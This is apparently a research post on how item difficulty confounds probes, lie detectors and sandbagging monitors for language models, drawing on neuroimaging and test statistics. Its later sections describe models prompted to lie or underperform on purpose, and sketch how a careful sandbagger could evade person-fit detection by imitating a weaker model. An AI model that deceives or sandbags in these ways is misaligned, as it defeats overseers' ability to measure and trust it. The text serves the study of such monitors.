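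Experiments could test such hypotheses more directly. Suk and Lyu define their effect by imagining a trial that assigns the irrelevant component at random, such as by teaching some pupils the vocabulary before the exam. This trial is easy to run with language models. A researcher could add the number of wheels to the prompt in a random half of attempts, or present the geometry problem in several layouts, and measure whether the gap between families narrows. If the gap closes, the researcher can keep the item in its new form. If it remains after every rewording, a second ability or a different strategy becomes a more likely explanation, and the researcher has to decide whether that belongs to the phenomenon under study.

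## Using the estimates when testing a probe or feature

With a difficulty estimate for every item, a researcher can test whether a probe or feature still separates phenomenon items from equally hard controls. Neuroimaging researchers debated much the same question a decade ago about decoding, in which they train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to predict what a person is seeing or doing. A classifier can succeed just because one task is harder than another.

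### The dispute over reaction time

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, used brain scans to decode which of two rules people were following. With the standard analysis, they appeared to decode the rules from activity in the prefrontal cortex. The result disappeared when they controlled for reaction time, a rough measure of how hard each person found each rule.

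The two rules took equally long on average, but some people were slower on one rule and some on the other. These opposite differences cancel in a comparison of average brain activity but not in decoding accuracy, which has no sign. A classifier that detects the difference in difficulty scores above chance for each person, whichever rule that person found harder.

The same thing could happen when researchers train a separate probe for each of several language models and average the AUROCs. Suppose the phenomenon items are harder than the controls for half of the models and easier for the other half. General difficulty b is then equal in the two sets, yet every probe can separate them by tracking how hard the items are for its own model. The researchers would need to control for each model's own pass rate, because controlling for b would not help.

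Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, tried two ways of removing reaction time from their own rule-decoding data and found that doing so made a negligible difference. Both findings can be right, since they come from different experiments, so it makes sense to check each dataset. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* did this by repeating its decoding analysis with reaction time included and testing whether accuracy changed.

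Todd and colleagues, in a passage quoted in Discover's *fMRI*, object only to claims that a brain region represents something, not to claims that its activity predicts behaviour. For language models, this distinction roughly matches the one between features and monitors. A monitor that predicts errors by detecting hard questions may still be useful, but it will fail if the link between difficulty and errors changes after deployment.

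### Five controls

| Control | Data needed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match items | Many spare items with difficulty estimates | Separation between sets of equal difficulty | Discards items and can inflate the result |
| Stratify | Both labels at every difficulty level | Whether the effect appears at each level | Difficulty still varies within a level |
| Add difficulty and domain to a regression | Overlap between the labels in difficulty and domain | The size of the effect with several attributes held fixed | Depends on the assumed shape of the relationship |
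| Remove difficulty from the activations | Activations and difficulty estimates for separate training and test items | Whether a probe works without linear difficulty information | Can remove the phenomenon or leak difficulty back in |
| Compare attempts within items | Several attempts at, or versions of, each item | Information about the attempt, not the item | The phenomenon must vary within an item |

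None of these controls helps when the source or instruction fixes the label.

#### Matching

Matching pairs each phenomenon item with a control of similar difficulty and discards the rest. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 phenomenon items and 20 of the 100 controls were hard. That allows 20 hard pairs and 20 easy ones, so 120 of the 200 items go unused. *Confounds in neuroimaging* makes a similar point about matching men and women on strength. Most of the discarded people would be very strong or very weak, so the classifier would also learn from a narrower range of strength.

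Matching after data collection can also bias the result upwards. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, decoded gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Brain size was the confounder, so they selected a subsample in which it no longer correlated with gender. Accuracy did not fall, although removing the confounder should have lowered it. Their simulations suggest that the selection tends to drop people who are hard to classify. This bias is a good reason to balance a dataset while building it, although it is unclear how large the bias would be for language-model probes.

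#### Stratifying with a reversed DIF test

Stratifying keeps all the items and compares the labels within each level of difficulty. For a feature that either fires or doesn't, the researcher can do this with the Mantel-Haenszel test, grouping items by difficulty where test developers would group test-takers by score.

| Part of the test | Ordinary DIF test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher counts | Respondents | Items |
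| Response | Right or wrong | Feature fires or doesn't |
| Groups | Two groups of respondents | Phenomenon and control items |
| Matching variable | Ability θ | Difficulty b |

In the example, the feature fires on 70% of hard items and 20% of easy ones, whatever the label. Among hard items, it fires on 56 phenomenon items and not on 24, and it fires on 14 controls and not on 6. Among easy items, the counts are 4 and 16 for the phenomenon and 16 and 64 for the controls. The common odds ratio is therefore

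α = (56 × 6 / 100 + 4 × 64 / 100) / (24 × 14 / 100 + 16 × 16 / 100) = 5.92 / 5.92 = 1

The odds ratio has fallen from 3.5 to 1. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.2, so 200 items are too few to rule out that the phenomenon doubles the odds of firing.

The test can also detect an effect that the imbalance hid. In the other earlier example, the phenomenon raised the firing rate by ten percentage points at both levels, but the feature fired on 48% of phenomenon items and 62% of controls overall. The odds ratio for the totals is 0.57, while the common odds ratio is 1.6. A researcher would need nearly three times as many items to distinguish 1.6 from 1.

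The reversed test needs no anchor items because the difficulty estimates come from models' answers, while the responses come from a feature. The test will therefore detect a feature that fires more on every phenomenon item. The phenomenon and control items still need difficulty estimates on the same scale.

Splitting the items at the median only partly controls for difficulty. If difficulty is normally distributed, 36% of its variance remains within the two halves, compared with about 10% within five equal-sized groups. A researcher who tests all 16,384 units of a typical sparse autoencoder at the 5% level should also expect about 800 false positives, so they need to set a stricter threshold and use fresh items to confirm the units that pass.

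For a probe, the simplest equivalent is to calculate the AUROC within each difficulty level and average the results. Another option is to shuffle the labels within levels and train a second probe on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in the reasoning instead of difficulty. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer, which happens more often for early positions. Shuffling keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between the labels and the activations. The probes trained on real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. In the feature example, a probe that tracked only difficulty would score 0.80 on both real and shuffled labels.

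Sometimes a researcher has to add items before a difficulty level contains both labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. In these benchmarks, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are almost the same label. The study adds obscure pre-cutoff questions, which the model often gets wrong, and tests its correctness probe only on pre-cutoff questions. Limiting the data this way would not work for studying refusals, because it would remove them.

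#### Regression for graded activations

Many features and all probe scores vary in strength, and turning them into "fires" or "doesn't fire" wastes information. A mixed-effects regression can use the full value y from each attempt at an item:

y = β₀ + β₁L + β₂b + β₃Lb + d + u + e

L is 1 for a phenomenon item and 0 for a control, and b is difficulty, with its average set to 0. β₁ is the effect of the phenomenon on an item of average difficulty, and β₃ is how much that effect changes as items get harder. d shifts all the items in a domain up or down, u does the same for a single item, and e varies between attempts. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each β directly but treats d and u as random draws from distributions. With only three or four domains, estimating a separate coefficient for each domain is better.

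The item term prevents the regression from counting repeated attempts as independent evidence. Suppose each of 100 items has ten attempts and 60% of the variation in y lies between items. For comparing phenomenon items with controls, those 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 156 independent ones.

A straight line in b may fit poorly, so the researcher should also try a curve. Sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on most texts, so it makes sense to test first whether the feature fires and then how strongly it fires on the texts where it does.

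To control for difficulty, a researcher can measure how much the probe adds to a baseline that already has difficulty and domain. Giving difficulty to the probe as an extra input does not control for it. Snoek and colleagues point out that accuracy usually rises when a model receives a confounder that predicts the label, and a single accuracy figure cannot show which input caused the rise.

The effect of controlling for difficulty can vary between samples. Kirin tested how well activations, averaged over all the text before the final-answer line, predicted success on logic questions. On 599 questions, the activations raised AUROC by 0.095 over a baseline built from text length and token confidence. Adding the number of proof steps and the prompt length to the baseline reduced this gain to 0.032, with an interval that included zero. On an earlier set of 680 questions, the same addition reduced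 the gain only from 0.111 to 0.106.

An accurate difficulty measure can leave a probe almost no room to improve on it. In the 128-problem dataset that Bulut analysed, the pass rate of a problem's other 255 attempts predicted whether an attempt succeeded with an AUROC of 0.981, so even a perfect probe could add only 0.019.

Researchers should also estimate pass rates from attempts that they don't use in the test. Leaving out only the attempt being predicted isn't enough, because within an item, the pass rate of the other attempts is always slightly lower when that attempt succeeded than when it failed. A regression with a term for each item can use that difference to recover every outcome.

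#### Removing difficulty from the activations

A researcher can also predict each activation from difficulty, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on the remainder. But when Snoek and colleagues removed brain size from their training and test data together, decoding accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance. The remainder has zero correlation with the confounder over the whole dataset, so any chance correlation in the training data is matched by an opposite one in the test data, and the classifier learns the wrong direction.

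The problem disappeared when they estimated the regression on the training part of each split and applied the same coefficients to the test part. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this approach gave a better estimate of performance on new data, but results were mixed when the new data came from a different distribution.

Subtraction can even put the confounder into the data. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in which the confounder was the label itself. A decision tree that predicted whether bank customers would take out a deposit had an AUROC of 0.75 before the subtraction and 0.98 after it. They then shuffled the inputs, which should have made prediction impossible, but the tree still scored 0.99 with the subtraction, compared with 0.48 without it.

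This happens because the subtraction moves each value by a tiny amount that depends on the confounder, and a flexible classifier can detect the shift. Logistic regression did not have this problem in their tests, so linear probes are probably safe. Nonlinear probes on sparse autoencoder features seem especially vulnerable. If a feature is exactly zero on most items and the fitted slope is 0.01, subtraction replaces each zero with a constant minus 0.01b, which reveals the item's difficulty. Shuffling the features first is a useful check, but Hamdan and colleagues constructed a case of leakage that it missed.

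#### Comparing attempts within items

The within-item comparison holds difficulty fixed without estimating it. It works when the phenomenon varies between attempts at the same item, or when the researcher can write versions of the item with and without the phenomenon. It fails for phenomena that are fixed by the question, such as the type of reasoning required.

Repeated attempts are informative only when their outcomes differ. If a model solves an item 95% of the time, five attempts have only a 23% chance of including both a success and a failure, while 50 attempts have a 92% chance. The results therefore apply mainly to items of intermediate difficulty for that model. When comparing two versions of an item, the researcher should check that their pass rates are similar, since the rewording may have made one harder.

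### Correcting for length in reasoning trajectories

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) combined an item response model with an adjustment of this kind to study whether a model's activations follow a different path on harder problems. Their main measure was directness, the straight-line distance between the first and last activations divided by the total length of the path between them.

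The obvious confounder is solution length. In a random walk, taking four times as many steps only doubles the average distance from the start, so directness halves. Models write more on hard problems, so their paths would look less direct even if nothing else changed.

They estimated difficulty with a Rasch model from 32 language models' repeated attempts at 500 problems in each of three domains. For each model, they then predicted directness from the logarithm of solution length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. The table gives the median correlations after this correction for six reasoning models and the ordinary models matched with them.

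| Domain | Reasoning models | Matched ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction, the median for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73. Harder problems had less direct paths in the raw data, but more direct paths relative to their length.

The new result depends on how length enters the correction. Using one over the square root of length gave nearly the same pattern across models (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the main results). Taking the logarithm of directness as well gave an unrelated pattern (−0.003), and comparing solutions within bands of similar length gave a roughly opposite one (−0.62). The disagreement with the bands is worrying because they assume the least about the shape of the relationship. Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning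 models still differed from ordinary ones on programming problems under all four corrections, so that difference is better supported than the figure of +0.41.

Another problem would remain whichever curve was chosen, because length is affected by difficulty and by other things too. An easy problem may have a very long solution because the model wandered, while a hard problem can need the same length without any wandering. At equal length, the hard problem would then have the more direct path even if difficulty had no effect of its own on how the model reasons.

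### What noisy estimates leave behind

Controlling for estimated difficulty removes only part of the bias caused by true difficulty. If phenomenon items are harder on average, then when a phenomenon item and a control have the same estimate, the phenomenon item's is more likely to be too low and the control's too high. The two items still tend to differ in true difficulty, so the problem affects matching and stratifying as well as regression.

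The size of the remaining bias depends on the reliability of the estimates, ρ, which is the share of their variance that reflects true difficulty, and on r, the correlation between the label and true difficulty. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, work out how a predictor, an outcome and a noisy measure of a confounder correlate with each other. With the label as predictor and the activation as outcome, those correlations imply that a linear regression leaves this share of the bias:

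remaining share = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρr²)

With ρ = 0.7 and r = 0.6, the share is 0.3 / 0.748, or 40%. The share would range from 0% with perfect estimates to 100% with useless ones.

In the 70%/20% example, r is 0.6. If 8% of the items are in the wrong difficulty level, ρ is about 0.7. The feature responds only to difficulty, but among items marked hard it then fires on 69% of phenomenon items and 57% of controls. This 12-point gap also appears among items marked easy and is 40% of the original 30-point gap. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1.7 instead of 1.

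If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reliability of a pass rate from n attempts is n / (n + 2).

| Attempts per item | Reliability | Bias remaining if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 6% |

The formula assumes that difficulty and the phenomenon have linear, additive effects on the activation, that the labels are correct, and that difficulty is the only confounder. It also assumes that errors in the difficulty estimates are unrelated to true difficulty, the label and the activation. Wrong answer keys in only one half of the dataset would violate this assumption, and the remaining bias could then be larger or smaller.

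A bigger dataset makes the leftover bias more likely to look statistically significant. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths that were related only through temperature. When they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, a false link remained significant in 92% of simulations of 120 days. With 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate was still 25% instead of the intended 5%.

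They also found that moderate reliability could produce more false positives than low reliability, but Zoh and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the predictor and the confounder are equally noisy. If the labels are accurate, a better difficulty measure always leaves less bias, so the finding is no reason to leave out a mediocre one.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the analysis. A simpler check is to calculate how unreliable the estimates would have to be for difficulty to explain everything. Let s be the share of the original effect that remains after the adjustment and q the correlation between the label and the estimated difficulties. Under the same assumptions, difficulty alone can explain the remaining effect only if

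ρ ≤ 1 − s(1 − q²)

If half the effect remains and q is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.63. A researcher with difficulty estimates from a hundred varied models could probably rule that out, but a researcher with only one other attempt per item could not.

### When the control removes a real effect

Controlling for difficulty can also remove a real effect of the phenomenon. Suppose the phenomenon is distraction, which a researcher creates by inserting an irrelevant passage into easy questions, and the passage makes half of them hard. A feature that fires on 70% of hard items and 20% of easy ones will fire on 20% of the original questions and 45% of the altered ones. The passage causes this increase of 25 percentage points, but when difficulty is held fixed, the odds ratio between altered and original questions is 1.

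This control is a mistake if the claim is that distraction changes the feature, because it removes a real effect. It is appropriate if the claim is that the feature represents distraction specifically, since any other source of difficulty would have the same effect. Measuring difficulty on the original questions would preserve the total effect of distraction, and reporting that total next to the adjusted effect would show how much of it comes from the change in difficulty.

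Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which kind of case it is. Zoh and colleagues note that reversing the arrow between the confounder and the predictor turns confounding into mediation, where the predictor affects the outcome through the other variable, but leaves every correlation unchanged. The researcher has to know, or find out by experiment, whether the phenomenon made the items hard.

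For example, in neuroimaging studies, certain brain regions respond more when a task involves conflicting information, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* reports that this difference disappeared after adjustment for reaction time. But according to the theory under test, reaction time measures conflict better than the researcher's own labels do, so the theory predicts the disappearance.

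Difficulty can also cause the phenomenon, as when a model guesses because it can't solve a problem. If the guessing labels are accurate and the model doesn't guess on every hard item, controlling for difficulty gives an unbiased but less precise estimate. When guessing and difficulty have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate is about five times what it would be with no correlation.

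Inaccurate labels make this worse. Difficulty then contains information about the true guesses that the labels lack, so the regression assigns part of the effect of guessing to difficulty. If the labels have a reliability of 0.7 and true guessing correlates with difficulty at 0.9, the adjusted effect is 44% of the unadjusted one, even if difficulty affects the feature only through guessing. A researcher who sees an effect shrink this much should check the labels before attributing the drop to difficulty.

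### What interventions add

Researchers can run a model on the same item twice, changing its activations in only one run. The item's difficulty is the same in both runs, so any difference in output comes from changing the activations. This comparison can show that the model uses a feature, which a probe's accuracy cannot.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing those shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly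 only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

The result is good evidence that a probe's weights are a poor indicator of what the model uses. The gap between the groups is less surprising given that the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed on held-out statements, to 12% versus 9%.

The experiment does not establish that the shared features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence that a statement is true, but features that favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, since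 an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

A "guessing" direction taken from items that were also harder may be partly a difficulty direction, and intervening on it does not rule this out. A better test would apply the same intervention to guessed items and to equally hard items on which the model did not guess. If accuracy falls by ten points on both, the direction has no specific connection to guessing. It would also help to apply an intervention of the same size along a known difficulty direction and see whether it has the same effect.

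An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed activations along a linear difficulty direction and found that larger pushes did not change the paths more. Difficulty may not shape the paths, or the model may use a different direction from the probe's. Later parts of the network can also compensate when a researcher removes a component. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. If it differs between hard and easy items, the measured effect of an intervention may depend on difficulty.

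## Telling lies and deliberate failure from honest mistakes

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it knows that the capital is Canberra, it has lied, and if it doesn't, it has made an honest mistake. Similarly, a failed task counts as sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only if the model could have succeeded. Both labels depend partly on the model's competence. Lies therefore tend to come from questions the model finds easy and honest mistakes from questions it finds hard, so a monitor meant to tell them apart can succeed by detecting difficulty.

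### Checking what a model believes

*Telling FIBS* trains its probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Belief is easiest to establish when the conversation contains the fact. If a tool reports that a payment failed and the model tells the user it went through, the transcript alone shows that the model had the right information. The paper's training data consists of such cases. Difficulty probably matters little in them, because the model only has to read the conversation.

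When the fact is not in the conversation, the researcher has to find out what the model believes. In one of its evaluations, *Telling FIBS* asks each MMLU question ten times without pressure and keeps only the questions for which the model picks the same letter every time. It then adds a note to the prompt saying that the answer key marks a particular option. The answer counts as deceptive if the note names a different option and the model argues for it, and as honest if the note names the model's original choice and the model repeats it.

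A question on which the model's answers vary will usually fail this check. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row. If it gives that answer 70% of the time, the chance is 3%.

But a model can pass the consistency check and still be wrong, because a model with a misconception gives the same wrong answer every time. It can even pass without having any belief about the subject. BgGPT seemed to answer "Yes" to every question about liars and truth-tellers, and if it did so on each repeat, it would pass on all of them. Rewording the question or reordering the options between repeats would expose some of these habits.

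### How the check brings difficulty back

Most questions that pass a belief check are easy. Suppose a researcher starts with 500 easy questions, which the model answers correctly 98% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it answers correctly 60% of the time. If the check requires ten correct answers out of ten, about 409 of the easy questions pass, but only about 3 of the hard ones do. The researcher then pressures the model into lying on the questions that passed, and collects honest mistakes for comparison by asking all 1,000 questions once without pressure.

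| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 409 | 3 |
| Honest mistakes | 10 | 200 |

A score based only on whether a question was easy would separate the lies from the honest mistakes with an AUROC of 0.97. The belief check made the lie labels more accurate but also almost completely confounded them with difficulty.

*Telling FIBS* avoids this problem by comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question, using 197 to 601 questions per model. For Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, its most flexible probe and a baseline without a probe both came close to a perfect AUROC. The baseline asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key and measured how strongly the model favoured answering no.

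This comparison contains few honest mistakes, because the model is presumably right about most questions that it answers the same way ten times. The deceptive answer is therefore usually wrong, so a probe that detected wrong answers would also do well. The questions that the model consistently gets wrong would be the most informative, because its honest answer to them is false and a deceptive one may be true.

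Consistent misconceptions are also a better comparison group for lies than ordinary mistakes are. Lies and consistent misconceptions are both false answers to questions on which the model has a settled view, so a probe could not separate them by detecting uncertainty. The researcher would still have to match the two groups on general difficulty b, which could differ because other models may share the misconceptions.

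Researchers can also control what the model knows. They could take questions the model cannot answer and put the correct answer in the prompt for a random half of the attempts, and an irrelevant passage of similar length in the other half. A false answer given under pressure is then a lie if the prompt contained the correct answer and a guess if it did not. Both halves use the same questions, so the questions' general difficulty and subject cannot explain a difference between the lies and the guesses. The model's ability to answer still differs between the halves, and no design can change that, because a false answer is a lie only if the model could have given the true one.

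### Three tests for lie detectors

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it. They collected 8,916 responses from three models to yes-or-no questions such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. To establish this default belief, they sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong.

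In these responses, the system prompt alone is enough to determine the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They then built three more tests in which truth conflicts with another property.

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes more probable than the true one.
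- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character with a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule and the false one follows it.

The table shows how well some of the probes ranked true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC. It describes each earlier probe by its training data.

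| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
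| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests on this model. Seven scored below chance on compliance, and the eighth scored zero on persona belief. As with Jayabahu's truth probes, a score near zero means the probe separates the answers well but by the wrong property. In the compliance test, that property could be the answer's likelihood rather than compliance, because the answer that follows the rule is probably also the more likely one.

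The new probe's training data includes questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so the true answer and the compliant answer differ on those questions. Von Klinski and colleagues say that the probe's perfect scores are therefore not very surprising. Its result on the persona responses is better evidence, since it was not trained on them. Passing the three tests also does not guarantee that a probe will do well elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" passed all three almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

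#### Could these confounders vary with difficulty?

The tests use simple facts and sums, and the persona dataset keeps only questions that all three models answer correctly as the assistant. Neither contains honest mistakes, so we can only infer how the three confounders relate to difficulty.

Likelihood has the clearest connection to difficulty. On an easy question, a model might give the true answer a probability of 95% and a particular false answer 1%. On a hard question, it might give the true answer 30% and a false one 40%, so its most probable answer is an honest mistake. A probe that followed likelihood would score the false answer to the easy question as a lie and the mistake as closer to the truth. It would seem to distinguish lies from mistakes when it had only detected how probable each answer was. The probe would no longer separate them if a prompt made the lie the most probable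 answer, as in the likelihood test.

Compliance probably varies with difficulty too, because some instructions take competence to follow. A model told to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly can do so reliably only if it can identify the right answer. If it guesses, it will give the wrong answer only half the time. Models may also break formatting rules more often on hard problems, for example by running out of space before writing the final answer.

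Persona belief should depend least on difficulty when the prompt states the belief, as it does in this test. When the model has to infer what a character would think, its knowledge of the character matters, which is separate from how hard the question is. A researcher could check all three by grouping questions by the model's neutral pass rate and repeating each test within the groups.

### False statements that are not lies

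In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues checked two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B for false alarms by applying them to responses that deceive nobody. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses in four of the tests, which included sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game and an actor reciting a line. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or played an alien newly arrived on Earth.

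The alien result may be less reassuring than it looks, since many of the responses the probes didn't flag may have been true. In the example the paper prints, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. When the model played a medieval peasant, whose printed response is false, one probe flagged 4% of responses and the other 96%.

Whether the peasant's statements count as false alarms when a probe flags them depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues label them honest because the falsehood comes from the character's limited knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues would label them lies, as they do for their medieval physician, because the default assistant would answer correctly. A probe that flagged every such statement would pass only the second test, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

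Gupta and colleagues also recommend testing deception probes on hallucinations, but none of the tests they describe contains an honest mistake. The closest is the one where the model plays a peasant, but the model has presumably learned that the human eye cannot see evil spirits. Honest mistakes are easy to collect, since any wrong answer given without pressure is a candidate. Sorting them by how consistently the model repeats them would show whether difficulty affects a lie detector's results. If the detector flagged 5% of the consistent mistakes and 40% of the inconsistent ones, it would be responding at least partly to uncertainty.

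### Detecting deliberate failure from a pattern of answers

It is hard to tell from a single failure whether a model was trying. Suppose a model deliberately fails one attempt in five and otherwise tries its best. Then 83% of its failures are deliberate on questions it can solve 95% of the time, compared with 33% on questions it can solve half the time and 22% on questions it can solve 10% of the time. A researcher who wants accurate sandbagging labels will therefore choose failures on easy questions, but comparing these with ordinary failures has the same flaw as comparing lies with mistakes.

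A whole set of answers is more informative. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, its total score may look normal, but its pattern of answers is improbable. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable. The most common is l_z, which starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success that the item response model predicts. The statistic compares l with the value expected of a respondent who fits the model:

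l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

A strongly negative l_z means that a model's answers are much less probable than expected for its estimated ability. Suppose a test has five easy items, which a model of average ability gets right 80% of the time, and five hard items, which it gets right 20% of the time. Three models each get five of the ten items right, so the one-parameter model gives them the same estimated ability.

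| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −2.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | −5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −10.5 | −3.2 |

The third model's answers contain six surprises: three failures on easy items and three successes on hard ones. A model of average ability that behaved normally would produce six or more surprises only about 0.6% of the time.

#### An audit of prompted sandbagging

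Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. Unusually, their sandbagging raised scores. They told the model in a system prompt that someone was evaluating it and that it should be as cautious as possible, so it refused more requests than usual. In some runs the instruction covered every request. In selective runs it covered only the model's weakest category of harm, or only requests containing a trigger phrase.

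The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 models behaving normally. At that threshold, l_z flagged at least 80% of the selective runs under each of three wordings of the prompt. It flagged only 35% of the uniform runs, and no more than 20% under two of the three wordings. A model that becomes more cautious on everything looks like a model with a higher refusal ability, so its pattern of answers still fits.

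Catching uniform sandbagging required an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Uniform caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69, while selective caution raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. A 40-item test that compared the new estimate with the old one flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. Running both must raise the number of false alarms, unless they flag the same honest models.

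It is unclear whether these rates would hold for a model that hides what it can do. Failing on purpose lowers the score instead of raising it, but l_z should change in the same way if the model fails only some of the items it could pass. A careful sandbagger could avoid detection by imitating a weaker model, passing every item below a chosen difficulty and failing every item above it. Its l_z would then be better than average. An earlier ability estimate would reveal the drop, but only if the model was not sandbagging when that estimate was made. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover models trained to evade the tests.

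A low l_z can also have an innocent cause, such as a wrong answer key or a model that is much stronger in one domain than in another. Estimating a separate ability for each domain would remove some of these false alarms. Even so, most flags will be wrong if sandbagging is rare. If one model in a hundred sandbags, and the test flags 90% of sandbagging models and 10% of the others, only about one flag in twelve is correct.

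#### Asking the model whether it is sandbagging

An investigator could also ask a model whether it underperforms on purpose and apply a lie detector to its denial. This works only if the model believes that it is underperforming on purpose. Researchers test such methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw or secret. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

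One of the model organisms in *Telling FIBS* fails mathematics questions asked in English and denies it. The paper's probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, the lowest of eight models. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing a mathematics question. The researchers take this as evidence that the model did not necessarily believe it had the habit until it saw an example.

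That may be right, but the example changed more than the model's belief. The false denials now followed a deliberately wrong answer to a mathematics question, while the honest denials followed tasks from other areas, so a probe that reacted to the wrong answer would also have improved. A useful control would have the model deny sandbagging after an honest mistake on an equally hard mathematics question. If the probe tracks the model's belief about sandbagging, its score should stay low.

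### Does reasoning become less faithful on hard questions?

Some monitors read a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. They depend on the reasoning being faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

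GPQA is limited to science and MMLU is not, so the two benchmarks differ in topic and style as well as difficulty. A lower rate on GPQA than on MMLU could come from any of these differences. Two benchmarks cannot separate them, for the same reason that three benchmarks could not separate types of reasoning.

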